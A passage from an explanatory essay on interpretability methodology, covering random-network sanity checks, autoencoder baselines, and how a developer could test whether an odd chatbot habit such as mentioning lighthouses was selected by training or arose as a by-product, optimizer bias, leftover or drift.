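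Even a random network responds consistently to each word, so a feature that detects one word is easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing about language. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a different random input vector, the predictions fell to about chance.

The trained models had more sophisticated features. Those in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while features in the random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few. The result is therefore a reason to doubt the scores, not evidence that training produces no meaningful features. Ge and colleagues likewise found that some features were present before training and gradually faded, while many more formed later.

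The autoencoder can also be the source of the problem. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, analyzed trained language models with autoencoders that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. The researchers also tested four common autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the designs explained about 71 percent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features.

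*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends formal statistical tests that compare trained networks with randomized ones, but calls this a low bar. Finding a structure only in trained networks shows that training produced it but not that the objective favored it, because by-products, optimizer biases and drift also arise during training and could pass the same test.

### Should "unselected" be the default?

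Biologists have long disputed whether the null hypothesis for an evolved trait should be that selection did not favor it. The best argument for using this null hypothesis for neural networks is that people can easily invent a purpose for a structure. If random networks yield features with convincing descriptions, a convincing description is poor evidence that a feature has a function. Assuming that training did not select for a structure would make researchers look for better evidence.

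There are also good reasons against it. Truly neutral traits may be less common in networks than in animal genomes, because gradient descent responds to even slight slopes and weight decay can remove structure that does nothing. "Unselected" is too vague to test, because it covers by-products, optimizer biases, leftovers and drift, and each of these explanations predicts different results. A developer who assumes an odd habit is an accident may not look for a faulty reward, like the one behind ChatGPT's references to goblins.

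Whether to presume that training selected for a trait should depend on the kind of trait. The presumption is reasonable for a complicated ability that clearly improves performance on the objective, but not for the particular neuron that carries out one step of that ability. For behavior on inputs unlike any in training, it is better to ask which broader disposition the behavior belongs to and where that disposition came from.

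### A model that likes lighthouses

Suppose a chatbot mentions lighthouses in 2 percent of its answers to unrelated questions, while its predecessor did so in 0.1 percent. The possible origins predict different results:

| Origin | Does the trait itself improve the objective? | Blocking it during training | New seeds | New optimizer, same objective | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for | Yes, at some stage | Hurts unless something can replace it | Returns, unless other traits work equally well | Usually returns | Grows as the objective improves |
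| By-product | No | Harmless if training can break the link | Returns if the link holds | Returns if the link holds | Grows along with the selected trait |
| Optimizer bias | No | Harmless | Returns | Changes | Often grows steadily, even after the objective levels off |
| Leftover | No | Harmless | Changes with the starting weights | May persist from the same starting weights | Present at the start, perhaps faintly |
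| Neutral drift | No | Harmless | Changes even with the same starting weights | Depends on the noise | Wanders without a steady direction |

The table leaves out ablation because any ablation result is compatible with all five origins. The rows show only typical patterns, and a trait with more than one origin will not match any row exactly.

The developer should first check that the change is real. If someone searches 1,000 topics for changes that would happen by chance one time in 100, about ten topics will show such a change by chance alone. Measuring lighthouse mentions again on new questions would show whether lighthouses were one of those topics.

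Next, the developer could test checkpoints from each stage of training. Suppose mentions of lighthouses stay at 0.1 percent until reinforcement learning and then climb to 2 percent. The developer could then replace the lighthouses in some answers with windmills and score both versions. If the lighthouse versions score higher, the reward favors lighthouses directly.

If the scores are equal, the lighthouses might still be a by-product of something else, such as a reward for vivid imagery. The developer could remove that reward and repeat the training stage with several random seeds. If lighthouses disappear in every run without the reward and appear in every run with it, they are probably a by-product. If runs with the reward instead produce models that favor lighthouses, clocks or moths depending on the seed, training selected for imagery and chance determined which image each model favored.

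If lighthouses instead return with every seed, even without the imagery reward, the developer could change the clipping rule or the division by answer length, since either could strengthen an existing habit. Penalizing lighthouse mentions would be less informative, because the model could easily write about beacons instead and the reward would probably not fall, whatever the habit's origin.

### What outsiders can't test

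Someone who can only chat with the model can measure how often it mentions lighthouses and compare that rate with the rate in other released versions. If the weights are downloadable, outsiders can also disable parts of the model, compare it with a randomized copy and fine-tune it with several seeds. But they need earlier checkpoints to tell when the habit appeared, and the training reward to score the edited answers. Repeating the original training would require the developer's data, code and computing power.

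Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely share checkpoints, even when they give researchers some access to a model's internals, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer. Open families such as Pythia provide many checkpoints, and some include training runs with different random seeds. But these models are much smaller than the leading ones, and larger models can behave differently, as Trott found with redundant attention heads.

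Developers can run more of these tests, but repeating the pretraining of their largest models would be extremely expensive even for them, while later stages are usually much cheaper to repeat. Outsiders could test many explanations of a strange habit without retraining anything if a company released checkpoints from before and after each stage and let them score edited answers with the reward it used in training.
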